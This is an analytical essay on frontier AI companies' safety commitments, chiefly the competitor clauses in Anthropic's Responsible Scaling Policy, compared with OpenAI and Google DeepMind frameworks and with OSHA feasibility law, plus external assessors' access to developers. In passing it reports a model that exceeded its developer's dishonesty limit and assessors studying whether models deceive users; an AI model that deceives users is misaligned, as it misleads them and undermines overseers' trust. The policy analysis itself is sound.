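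The first version of the policy, published in September 2023, matched levels of model capability with sets of safeguards. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, quotes the policy's narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it.

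The second version, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without "equivalent" protections. This exception no longer required an emergency or a bad actor, so an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could trigger it. If Anthropic used the exception, it would also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

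Many people still thought the commitment to pause was firm. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. They were less troubled than others when Anthropic dropped the commitment, because it had always had an exception and they already doubted that the company would pause.

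In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* removed the promise to hold back models whose risks the company could not keep acceptable. It also turned stronger future safeguards, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had.

Williams and Freund point out that the new version also reversed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This change probably matters more than how broad the old exception was, because the stronger safeguards no longer apply when nobody knows what rivals are doing.

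### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The competitor clauses are now in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update. They cover three scenarios.

| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
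| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at "comparable (or lower)" effort or cost | To make "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

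The appendix doesn't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. If four rivals are about to build highly capable models and only three of them can show that theirs are safe, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its competitors are careful, so it has no duty to delay. The company says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. It added that sentence in April 2026 and described it as mostly a clarification.

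Models may soon meet the definition of "highly capable," if they don't already. A model qualifies if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which includes a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. The company judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold.

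Even so, the first two scenarios may rarely apply. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes company plans that rest on a race among many developers. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an excerpt in which Amodei says American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If a few months counts as "soon", Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a lead. The scenario with careful competitors requires strong evidence about all of them, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI companies.

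The promise to match a better safeguard is easier to trigger because one good example is enough. Its unusual cost test compares Anthropic's cost with the rival's. Suppose a rival's filter against dangerous requests costs $10 million a year. If Anthropic could run it for $11 million, it would have to make a significant effort to match it. If Anthropic's different systems raised the cost to $40 million, the promise would not apply, even if the filter prevented $1 billion of expected harm. Like the feasibility test for workplace rules, this test leaves out the size of the benefit. Williams and Freund still welcome the promise because it encourages companies to compete on safety.

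### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat competitors

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

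Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented certain safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would benefit society much less if only one company adopted them. It warned that Google's own adoption might depend on whether other developers took similar steps, but it didn't specify how many would have to do so or what evidence Google would need.

| Policy | Starting point if rivals' conduct is unknown | Duty to explain a decision based on competitors |
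|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Stronger safeguards apply | Make a case for regulation to the US government |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existing protections apply | Explain the reasoning in a Risk Report |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stronger safeguards apply | Acknowledge the adjustment publicly |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Unclear | None in the clause |

OpenAI's clause is the strongest of the current forms because the company needs evidence before it weakens its safeguards. But if its least careful rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could drop many of its own and still meet the requirement to be more protective than that rival. The requirement not to increase overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it.

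### Marginal risk

That judgment depends on marginal risk, the risk a developer's model adds to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose five companies sell models that could each help a criminal group build a weapon, and together they create a 1% annual chance of an attack. If one company withdrew its model, the criminals could use another, so the chance might fall only to 0.98%. Each company could truthfully claim a marginal risk of 0.02 percentage points. The five claims add up to 0.1 points, although the models together cause the entire 1%.

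Marginal risk is therefore useful for predicting what one company can achieve alone, but misleading as a measure of whether the industry is acting responsibly. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If the industry's absolute risk is high and Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, Anthropic must use its Risk Report to compare its safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

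These rules expose the argument to criticism, but they set no level of risk at which it no longer applies. Williams and Freund warned that keeping the old pause commitment with its exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate its marginal risk. Some of that temptation remains under the current policy, because a low estimate still makes it easier to go ahead.

### The argument against stopping alone

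Anthropic justifies the 2026 change by arguing that if a developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead and total risk rises. It concludes that a duty to stop alone is not worth keeping. The company adds that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and admits that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Whether a developer would lose its lead by stopping depends on how long it stops. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If its closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half the lead. The premise that stopping would lose the lead is more convincing for the highest levels of security, which Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, considers unachievable for now.

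A developer in second place can also influence the others. Amodei says new recruits tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that this works to some extent without a lead, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession against him, arguing that racing for first place also makes everyone else race faster.

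Every developer can claim that a less careful rival would take the lead in its place, but they can't all be right. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. xAI, however, released a model that exceeded the company's own limit for dishonesty. The claim may be true of some rivals and false of others, so a company that relies on it should identify the rival it expects to take over.

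Amodei worries mainly that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. That worry is a better reason to reject a long pause than a short one. He estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would more likely help another American company than a Chinese one.

Suppose Anthropic and one rival each create a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, or about 2% together. New safeguards would reduce Anthropic's share to 0.1% but give the rival the lead. Total risk would rise only if taking the lead pushed the rival's share above 1.9%, almost double its original level. This could happen, particularly if the rival starts cutting corners to stay ahead, but anyone who claims that the safeguards would raise total risk needs evidence of an effect that large.

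The calculation also leaves out how others might react. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted collective action. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research paused as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Mowshowitz worries that if a company known for caution accepts the logic of a race, it will encourage others to abandon their own caution.

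Karnofsky replies that there has been too little political will to slow AI down, so a lone pause would probably not have led to strong regulation. The evidence in February 2026 supported him. The evidence is less clear now because Amodei himself has called for the industry to slow down and for Congress to pass binding legislation.

Even if the first three steps are right, they justify dropping only the unilateral promises that would make a company lose its lead. Williams and Freund suggest others that Anthropic could keep whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models.

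They nevertheless prefer the new policy to two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and honoured it, but it might then have fallen behind. Or it could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down the danger. Their comparison leaves out a third option, which was to keep strong safeguards as the starting point and make the exception harder to use, as OpenAI had already done.

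Mowshowitz accepts that announcing the change was better than breaking the promise later. He still thinks Anthropic should face consequences, since people relied on the old promise and now have less reason to believe new ones. He expects the company to cite its competitors whenever stopping would be expensive. He has promised to admit he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost.

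The recent delay is some evidence against his prediction. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Neither step proves the competitor clauses are strong, because Anthropic took both steps by choice and can decide when to end them.

### Why a common rule costs less to follow

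Workplace law has long dealt with the same complaint about competition. OSHA judges economic feasibility for a whole industry, because a rule that binds every employer removes most of the competitive disadvantage of complying. A developer that makes a safety promise alone lacks that protection, so its complaint is reasonable.

A mill that cleans its air protects its own workers whatever other mills do, but a developer that secures its model doesn't protect anybody from a rival's unsecured one. Competition therefore puts a developer that acts alone at a disadvantage and also reduces the benefit of acting, so the case for a common rule is even stronger than it was for cotton dust.

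A company may accept a much longer wait if its rivals must also wait. According to *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants all AI companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research, but Anthropic has unilaterally promised to wait only 14 days. In the forecasting model the paper uses, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37.

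A common rule could also make some safeguards cheaper. Anthropic's recommendations call for security against the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, so developers inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by one another. However, an American law would not bind Chinese developers, and Lifland concludes that very low risk would probably require an international agreement.

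Williams and Freund argued in March 2026 that a company with Anthropic's view of competition should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November essay partly answers them by proposing federal requirements for testing, outside evaluators and limits on the speed of development, while letting states impose stricter rules in most areas.

### A two-firm example

A and B are rival developers, each with an expected annual profit of $10 billion before the costs below. A safeguard costs $2 billion a year in delays. If only one firm adopts it, customers worth $3 billion a year move to the other. Each model without the safeguard also costs each firm $2 billion a year in expected damage, because a disaster would hurt the whole industry. The table gives A's profit first, in billions of dollars.

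| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | 8, 8 | 3, 11 |
| **A does not adopt** | 11, 3 | 6, 6 |

If A promises to adopt the safeguard whatever happens, B earns $11 billion by refusing and only $8 billion by adopting it too, so B refuses and A earns $3 billion. If neither makes a promise, both refuse and earn $6 billion each, which is $2 billion less than each would earn if both adopted it.

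A conditional promise can solve this problem. Suppose A commits to adopt the safeguard if B does, and each can see what the other is doing. B then earns $8 billion if it adopts and $6 billion if it doesn't, so it adopts and A follows. The promise must be binding, because A could earn an extra $3 billion by breaking it after B has adopted. A law with an expected penalty above $3 billion would make adoption the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. The regulator would need to inspect the firms, but they would no longer need to monitor each other.

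Poor information can make the conditional promise empty. Suppose A will act only on strong evidence, and B has a probability *p* of being able to prove that it has adopted the safeguard. If B succeeds, it earns $8 billion. If it fails, A does nothing and B earns $3 billion. B's expected profit from adopting is:

8*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + 5*p*

B can earn $6 billion by refusing, so it adopts only if *p* is at least 60%. At 50%, adoption would earn B $5.5 billion on average, so B refuses. A sees no evidence and refuses as well. A has kept its promise, but nobody has adopted the safeguard.

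Deception makes this worse. If B has a 20% chance of convincing A that it has a safeguard when it doesn't, refusing to adopt one brings B an average of $7 billion. B will then adopt the safeguard only if it has at least an 80% chance of proving that the safeguard is real.

More competitors also make the evidence harder to obtain. If A needs proof from four rivals and has an independent 90% chance of getting it from each, A has only a 66% chance of getting it from all four. Appendix A's scenario with careful competitors has this weakness because it requires strong evidence about every relevant rival.

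Whether firms start with a safeguard in place can matter as much as what they can prove about using it. Suppose neither firm can prove that it uses the safeguard. If both start with it and each may drop it only after confirming that the other has dropped it, both keep it and earn $8 billion. If both start without it and each must see proof that the other has adopted it first, neither adopts it and both earn $6 billion. Under the first rule, B could still secretly drop the safeguard and earn $11 billion until A found out. With these figures, B has no financial reason to cheat if A has at least a 60% chance of catching it in time to respond.

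Anthropic has proposed that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures at its own offices. If competitors did the same, Anthropic would have better evidence about who was close to building a highly capable model. It would still need separate tests of competitors' safeguards to know whether their models were safe.

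## Who must prove that a safeguard is infeasible

Unclear evidence counts against the side with the burden of proof. The word "feasible" can therefore require a safeguard when the developer must prove it infeasible, but excuse its absence when someone else must prove it feasible. Who has the burden matters a great deal for AI, because developers hold most of the evidence about what their safeguards cost and how well they work.

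### Four ways to assign the burden

OSHA must support a new standard with substantial evidence, which is evidence a reasonable person might accept as adequate. *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* notes that this test is stricter than the one for most agencies' rules, though courts consider it fairly generous to the agency. Judges may uphold a strict limit based on disputed evidence even if they would have decided differently. They may also uphold a decision not to set a stricter limit, as in the chromium case.

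Many hazards are not covered by a specific standard. For these, the general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause has no feasibility qualifier, but courts have added one. In *National Realty* (1973), a foreman died after riding on the outside of a front-end loader, which toppled onto him. The company already had a policy against such rides. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress meant the duty to be achievable, and it set aside the citation because the government had not shown what else the company should have done. The government must name specific measures and show that they are feasible and likely to help.

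An employer that breaks a specific standard can raise the infeasibility defence, but it must prove that compliance was infeasible. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which hears challenges to citations, used to require proof that compliance was impossible, so the defence rarely helped when a measure was possible in theory but wholly impractical. In *Dun-Par Engineered Form Co.* (1986), the commission replaced "impossible" with "infeasible".

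*Dun-Par* also required the government to prove that some alternative protection was available. A federal appeals court rejected this requirement in 1988, and the commission abandoned it in *Seibel Modern Manufacturing & Welding Corp.* (1991). An employer must now prove both that the required safeguard was infeasible and that it either used another form of protection or had no feasible alternative. Suppose a roofer proves that guardrails won't hold on an old roof, but neither side has any evidence about safety nets. The roofer would win under *Dun-Par* but lose under *Seibel*. *Seibel* therefore gives employers a reason to look for an alternative safeguard before an inspector arrives.

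In Britain, once prosecutors have proved that people were exposed to a risk, section 40 of the 1974 Act requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The defendant in *R v Davies* (2002) argued that this violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal disagreed because he had chosen to run a regulated business, he was in the best position to know what he could have done, and the offence carried no prison sentence. Parliament has since allowed prison sentences for such offences, so the last reason no longer applies, but the argument about knowledge still does.

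Suppose the evidence on whether a factory could fit a safety device is evenly balanced. The table shows the likely result in each setting.

| Setting | Who must prove what | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA issues a standard requiring the device | OSHA must have substantial evidence that it is feasible | The standard survives |
| OSHA cites the factory under the general duty clause | The government must prove that the device was feasible and would help | The citation fails |
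| The factory breaks a standard requiring the device | The employer must prove that the device was infeasible, and that it used an alternative or had none | The citation stands |
| British prosecutors charge the factory with exposing workers to the risk | The accused must prove that fitting the device was not reasonably practicable | Conviction |

### Killer whales and the nature of a business

In February 2010, a killer whale called Tilikum pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into the pool during a show at SeaWorld in Orlando, and she drowned. Tilikum had killed another trainer in Canada in 1991. OSHA had no standard for work with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause. It wanted physical barriers or a minimum distance between trainers and whales during shows. An administrative law judge upheld the citation but cut the fine to $7,000, a tenth of what OSHA had proposed.

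SeaWorld lost its appeal two to one in the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Thomas E. Perez* (2014). The government had to prove that the hazard existed, that SeaWorld or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible measure would eliminate or materially reduce it. The government also had to show that SeaWorld's safety programme, which trained staff to spot warning signs in the whales' behaviour, was inadequate.

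Much of the government's evidence came from SeaWorld. The company's incident reports described whales that had attacked without warning or ignored emergency procedures, and its managers had repeatedly urged staff to be careful. The government had lost an earlier case because it lacked this kind of evidence. It wanted the Postal Service to give letter carriers different reflective clothing, but couldn't show that drivers had hit carriers because the existing clothing was hard to see, or that the new clothing would have helped.

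SeaWorld had also made feasibility easy to prove, because after Brancheau's death it kept trainers away from Tilikum and ended deep-water performances with all its whales. It never argued that these measures were technologically or economically infeasible. Its lawyer, Eugene Scalia, argued instead that the clause could not "force a company to change the very product it offers the public" (Claims Journal, 2014).

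The majority answered that the measures left SeaWorld's essential business intact. Tilikum could still perform almost all the same behaviours from behind a barrier, and the company had told the court that a sense of danger to its trainers was not essential to its shows.

Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented. In sports and entertainment, he wrote, "the product is the production", so OSHA can't make the work safer without changing what the company sells. He relied on *Pelron* (1986), in which the review commission threw out a citation against a chemical manufacturer. In that case, OSHA had defined the hazard as the mere possibility that a dangerous chemical would accumulate, which no manufacturer of such products could rule out. He thought OSHA could not ban close contact with whales, just as it could not ban tackling in American football. OSHA's lawyers said tackling was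 intrinsic to football but didn't explain why close contact was not intrinsic to SeaWorld's shows.

The majority didn't explain the difference either, because it found that SeaWorld had raised the comparison too late. But Kavanaugh's alternative has a serious weakness because it would let industries define their own activities, so a company could protect almost any hazard by making it part of the show. The majority relied on better evidence, namely what SeaWorld had already given up without any sign of lost profits.

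A company that adds safeguards after an accident helps prove that they were feasible, so SeaWorld might have had a stronger case if it had changed nothing. An AI developer that pauses a release or restricts access to a model takes a similar legal risk. A law could reduce that risk by barring the use of voluntary safeguards as evidence of past violations, while still allowing regulators to rely on them when setting future requirements.

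### OSHA's proposal to adopt part of the dissent

In July 2025 OSHA announced that it provisionally agreed with Kavanaugh. Its *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) proposes an exemption that would apply only when the activity is integral to a "professional or performance-based occupation", the hazard cannot be eliminated without fundamentally altering or prohibiting the activity, and the employer has made reasonable efforts to control the hazard in ways that don't alter the activity's nature.

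The last condition creates a residual duty, so SeaWorld could have kept close contact in its shows but might still have had to provide emergency air supplies for trainers. The draft doesn't define its key terms or assign the burden of proving the conditions. If the government had to disprove them, it would need to prove that removing the hazard would not fundamentally change the show, which is largely a matter of opinion.

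OSHA argues that broad use of the clause against inherently risky professions could raise a "major question", an issue so important that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide it. The argument looks weak because OSHA itself estimates that the exemption would affect about 1,500 workers and save employers about $514,000 a year. OSHA did not estimate how many injuries might result.

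The exemption could be much broader than the draft's list of sectors, which includes animal handling and some journalism, because the list is only illustrative. The law firm Jenner & Block points out in *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape* that the reasoning applies to any occupation with inherent risks. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Agency Eyes New Limits on Catch-All Enforcement Clause* gives emergency response as an example. In *EPI comment on OSHA's "Interpretation of the General Duty Clause" proposed rule*, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank focused on workers, opposed the change.

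Public comment closed on 1 November 2025, according to OSHA's *Deregulatory Rulemaking*. In July 2026 the agency still listed the exemption as a proposed rule and planned an August hearing, according to J. J. Keller's *OSHA publishes long-awaited Regulatory Agenda* (2026). But the August schedule in Keeling's *Hearing and Post-Hearing Procedures for OSHA's Proposed Deregulatory Rules* (2026) covered four hearings, all on other proposals.

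### When a dangerous ability is the product

An AI developer could make SeaWorld's argument about a model that finds security flaws in software. Security teams would buy the model for the same ability that makes it useful to criminals. The general duty clause protects only employees, so it would not cover attacks on the public, but an AI law with similar wording would raise the same question.

Much would depend on how the regulator defined the hazard. If the hazard were the model's ability to find flaws, only removing that ability would eliminate it, and the developer could cite *Pelron*. If the hazard were that anyone could use the ability without checks, the developer could verify customers' identities, monitor their requests and limit the most powerful functions to trusted security teams. Like the barriers at SeaWorld, these measures would let the business continue.

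Suppose the model has 10,000 customers who each pay the same amount. Identity checks would drive away 500 of them, while training the model to refuse all work on security flaws would drive away 9,000. Under the SeaWorld majority's approach, the checks would probably be feasible, because the developer would keep its product and 95% of its revenue. The refusals would be much harder to defend as feasible. Under OSHA's proposed exemption, the developer could keep the model's ability to work on security flaws but would probably still have to introduce the checks as a reasonable effort.

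Kavanaugh's argument is weaker here than it was for SeaWorld. He objected to protecting willing performers from risks they had accepted, whereas a hospital whose computers are hacked has not accepted that risk. The developer could respond that it doesn't control criminals. In a 1995 case, an administrative law judge accepted a similar argument from a company that managed apartment buildings and could not prevent violence by residents. The D.C. Circuit distinguished that case because SeaWorld controlled its trainers' contact with the whales. A developer that runs its model on its own servers also controls access to it. If the developer has given up that control by publishing the model's weights for anyone to download, a regulator would have to consider whether it was feasible to keep them private.

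To ban such a model altogether, a regulator would need a rule that directly limits residual risk, as the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, rather than one that requires feasible safeguards.

### Who defines "feasible" after *Loper Bright*

The judges in the SeaWorld and chromium cases started from deference to OSHA's reasonable interpretations of the Act. The Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), although courts may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

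*Loper Bright* changes less for workplace safety than it might seem to. The Supreme Court had already defined "feasible" in the cotton dust case, and *Loper Bright* didn't overturn earlier rulings. Judges also still defer to OSHA's findings of fact. Courts decide whether a measure that changes the product can be "feasible", but whether a barrier would protect trainers is still mainly a question of evidence. Even if a court rejected OSHA's new reading of the general duty clause, the agency could still narrow its enforcement by choosing not to issue citations.

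The effect could be greater for a new federal AI law, because no court would have interpreted its terms. If Congress required "feasible" safeguards without defining the term, the responsible agency could propose a meaning, but the courts would make the final decision. Developers would therefore have more reason to challenge a strict interpretation.

*Loper Bright* also accepts that Congress can give an agency discretion, and mentions "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that may do so. This partly reverses the usual ranking of qualifiers. "Appropriate" is weak in a company's own promise, because the company decides what it means, but in a statute that tells an agency to require "appropriate" safeguards, it might give the agency more freedom than "feasible" would. Congress could remove much of the doubt by writing "feasible, as determined by the agency" and listing the factors the agency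 must consider. State courts apply their own rules on deference, so *Loper Bright* does not settle how much weight California's judges should give to a state agency.

### Evidence that only the developer has

OSHA can gather its own evidence from air samples and industry surveys, but the evidence for an AI safeguard is mostly in the developer's internal records. To judge whether a filter is feasible, a regulator needs to know how many dangerous requests it stops, how many harmless ones it blocks, and how much computing power it uses. The reasoning in *R v Davies* therefore supports making the developer prove infeasibility.

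But a developer with the burden of proof can still choose which evidence to present. Suppose it tests 12 versions of a filter. Nine increase its computing costs by 30%, and three work equally well but increase costs by only 5%. If it submits only the results for the nine expensive versions, the regulator may accept that filtering is infeasible. To prevent this, a law would have to require developers to keep and hand over all their test results, and let the regulator run its own tests. The case against SeaWorld depended on records like these. The government's expert had reviewed nearly 100 of its incident reports.

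A strict burden can also be unfair to the developer. Nobody can prove that no alternative safeguard exists, and a small company can't test every idea in the research literature. A reasonable compromise would require the developer to address every safeguard that a competitor already uses or that the regulator names. If the developer had no evidence on one of these, it would lose, as the roofer does under *Seibel*.

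### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore oil installations have needed one since the 1990s, and an operator can't start production until the regulator has accepted it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has also introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to public release. OpenAI doesn't need a regulator to accept the case before either step.

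Safety cases require the developer to explain why a model is safe, instead of requiring critics to prove that it is dangerous. This is an advantage, but a safety case doesn't necessarily show whether a further safeguard is feasible. A developer might argue convincingly that the annual chance of a disaster is 1 in 100,000 without mentioning a cheap measure that would reduce it to 1 in a million. Under a "reasonably practicable" duty, the developer would also have to explain why it had rejected that measure.

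A safety case could supply this evidence if it listed the main safeguards the developer considered and rejected, with the measured cost and effect of each. A reviewer could then repeat the most important measurements. Without such a list, the reviewer can assess the safeguards the developer chose but may never learn about the others.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors can give the public some of the evidence that developers hold. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but those tests mainly measured the models' abilities. METR saw more of a company's internal reasoning when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and received answers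 to more than two dozen questions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to those models' unedited written reasoning. Each company approved which confidential information METR could disclose. METR said that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted in the report. Such a statement helps readers judge whether a redaction might have hidden a serious problem.

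Anthropic and OpenAI announced closer arrangements in late 2026. The table is based on Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
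| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits the staff's access better than their authority, because bank examiners report to a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR has no legal power over Anthropic.

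The assessors could still undermine a false claim of infeasibility. Suppose a developer says that it can't monitor all its AI agents because monitoring would make them too slow. An assessor with access to the system could measure the delay and report that it was only half a second. Nobody would have to act on the finding, but the developer would have trouble repeating its claim to customers, a regulator or a court.

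Whether an assessor makes such a measurement depends on its task. An organisation that studies whether models deceive their users may have no reason to examine what a safeguard costs. Cost figures are also commercially sensitive, so a company might redact the numbers that would disprove its claim. A requested delay could mean the public learns about a feasible safeguard only after the model's release.

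Because METR is present at both companies, it may be able to tell that one company's claim of infeasibility is doubtful if the other runs the same safeguard cheaply. But it would probably need both companies' permission to publish the details of a comparison, and the company that looked worse would have little reason to agree.

Regulators and courts can give such findings legal force. The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers, so it could investigate a safeguard that an assessor had found workable. In an American negligence case, an injured person could use a published report as evidence that a precaution was available, though the developer could dispute it. A legislature could go further by giving the regulator the unredacted reports. It could also bar developers from claiming that a safeguard is infeasible if they prevent an assessor from measuring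 its cost and performance.

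## How claims of infeasibility have held up

Regulators and courts usually have to judge a claim of infeasibility before anyone has seriously tried to comply. In American workplace law, industries have often called a safeguard impossible or ruinous and then adopted it at a bearable cost. But some of these claims were right, and many others remain untested.

### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride is a gas that manufacturers turn into PVC plastic. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that normally strikes no more than 20 to 30 people a year. The exposure limit was then 500 parts per million (ppm). According to the Second Circuit's *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), Dow Chemical had recommended 50 ppm in 1961, but the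 industry kept to 500.

OSHA cut the limit to 50 ppm in April 1974 as an emergency measure. Four days later, a laboratory working for the industry reported the same cancer in mice at 50 ppm. OSHA then proposed to ban any detectable exposure, and in October it set a limit of 1 ppm averaged over eight hours.

In March the Manufacturing Chemists' Association called any limit below 50 ppm "all but impossible to meet", according to the Cry Wolf Project, a campaign site that collects industry predictions. But in June the Wall Street Journal reported that the industry had proposed a ceiling of 25 ppm for plants handling the raw gas, falling to 10 ppm by 1977.

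The companies now said that OSHA's proposal was impossible. A vice president of the manufacturer Tenneco called it "unrealistic and impossible" (Rolman, 1974, *Vinyl Chloride Coasts On Safety Seen High*, Washington Post). In July a representative of Hooker Chemical testified that the company could not meet the standard and keep its plants running.

OSHA's own consultant, Foster D. Snell, largely agreed. It thought engineering could not reliably bring average exposure below 2 to 5 ppm in plants that made the gas, or below 10 to 15 ppm in PVC plants. It expected the price of the gas to rise by about 4% if the plants making it met a target of 2 to 5 ppm, but by about 72% if they had to eliminate detectable exposure.

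OSHA admitted that no manufacturer had shown it could reach 1 ppm and that some jobs would stay above that level in the near future. Its best evidence was the speed of recent progress. Goodrich had cut average exposure in several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm within months.

The manufacturers sued, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, upheld the rule in January 1975. Tom Clark, a retired Supreme Court justice, wrote in the court's opinion that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". He noted that many of them still sent workers into reactors to chip residue off the walls, although machines or high-pressure water could do the job.

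Clark also relied on respirators, which the rule required wherever engineering fell short. He called the standard "entirely feasible" because firms could combine the two, so he didn't have to decide whether engineering alone would be enough. Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* says the court dealt with feasibility "almost cursorily". The criticism is fair, since Clark never explained what was wrong with the consultant's price forecast.

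The outcome supported him anyway. *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found that manufacturers of vinyl chloride and PVC fully complied within 18 months, although the rule had allowed seven years. In a later survey, companies put their spending at $228 million to $278 million. They mostly fixed leaks, improved ventilation, modified reactors and automated work, as OSHA had expected. A new "stripping" process, available within a year, also reduced exposure and improved PVC production. The rule raised costs and reduced capacity only modestly.

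Even with "full compliance", the air may not have been clean everywhere. A survey of ten plants for NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace health, found that some operators, loaders and laboratory technicians were still exposed to more than 1 ppm. These measurements may have been taken before the 18 months ended, and the rule allowed such levels if workers wore respirators.

### What the vinyl chloride forecasts measured

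People often quote the 1974 forecasts as if they all predicted the cost of the final rule, but they measured different things.

| Forecast | Source | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| "All but impossible" | Manufacturing Chemists' Association, March | Any limit below 50 ppm |
| 2.2 million jobs lost | The industry, June | A complete shutdown of vinyl chloride fabrication |
| At least $10 million and two to three years | Tenneco, June | Reaching about five times the proposed level |
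| At least 50,000 jobs lost | Hooker Chemical, July | The proposed ban on detectable exposure |
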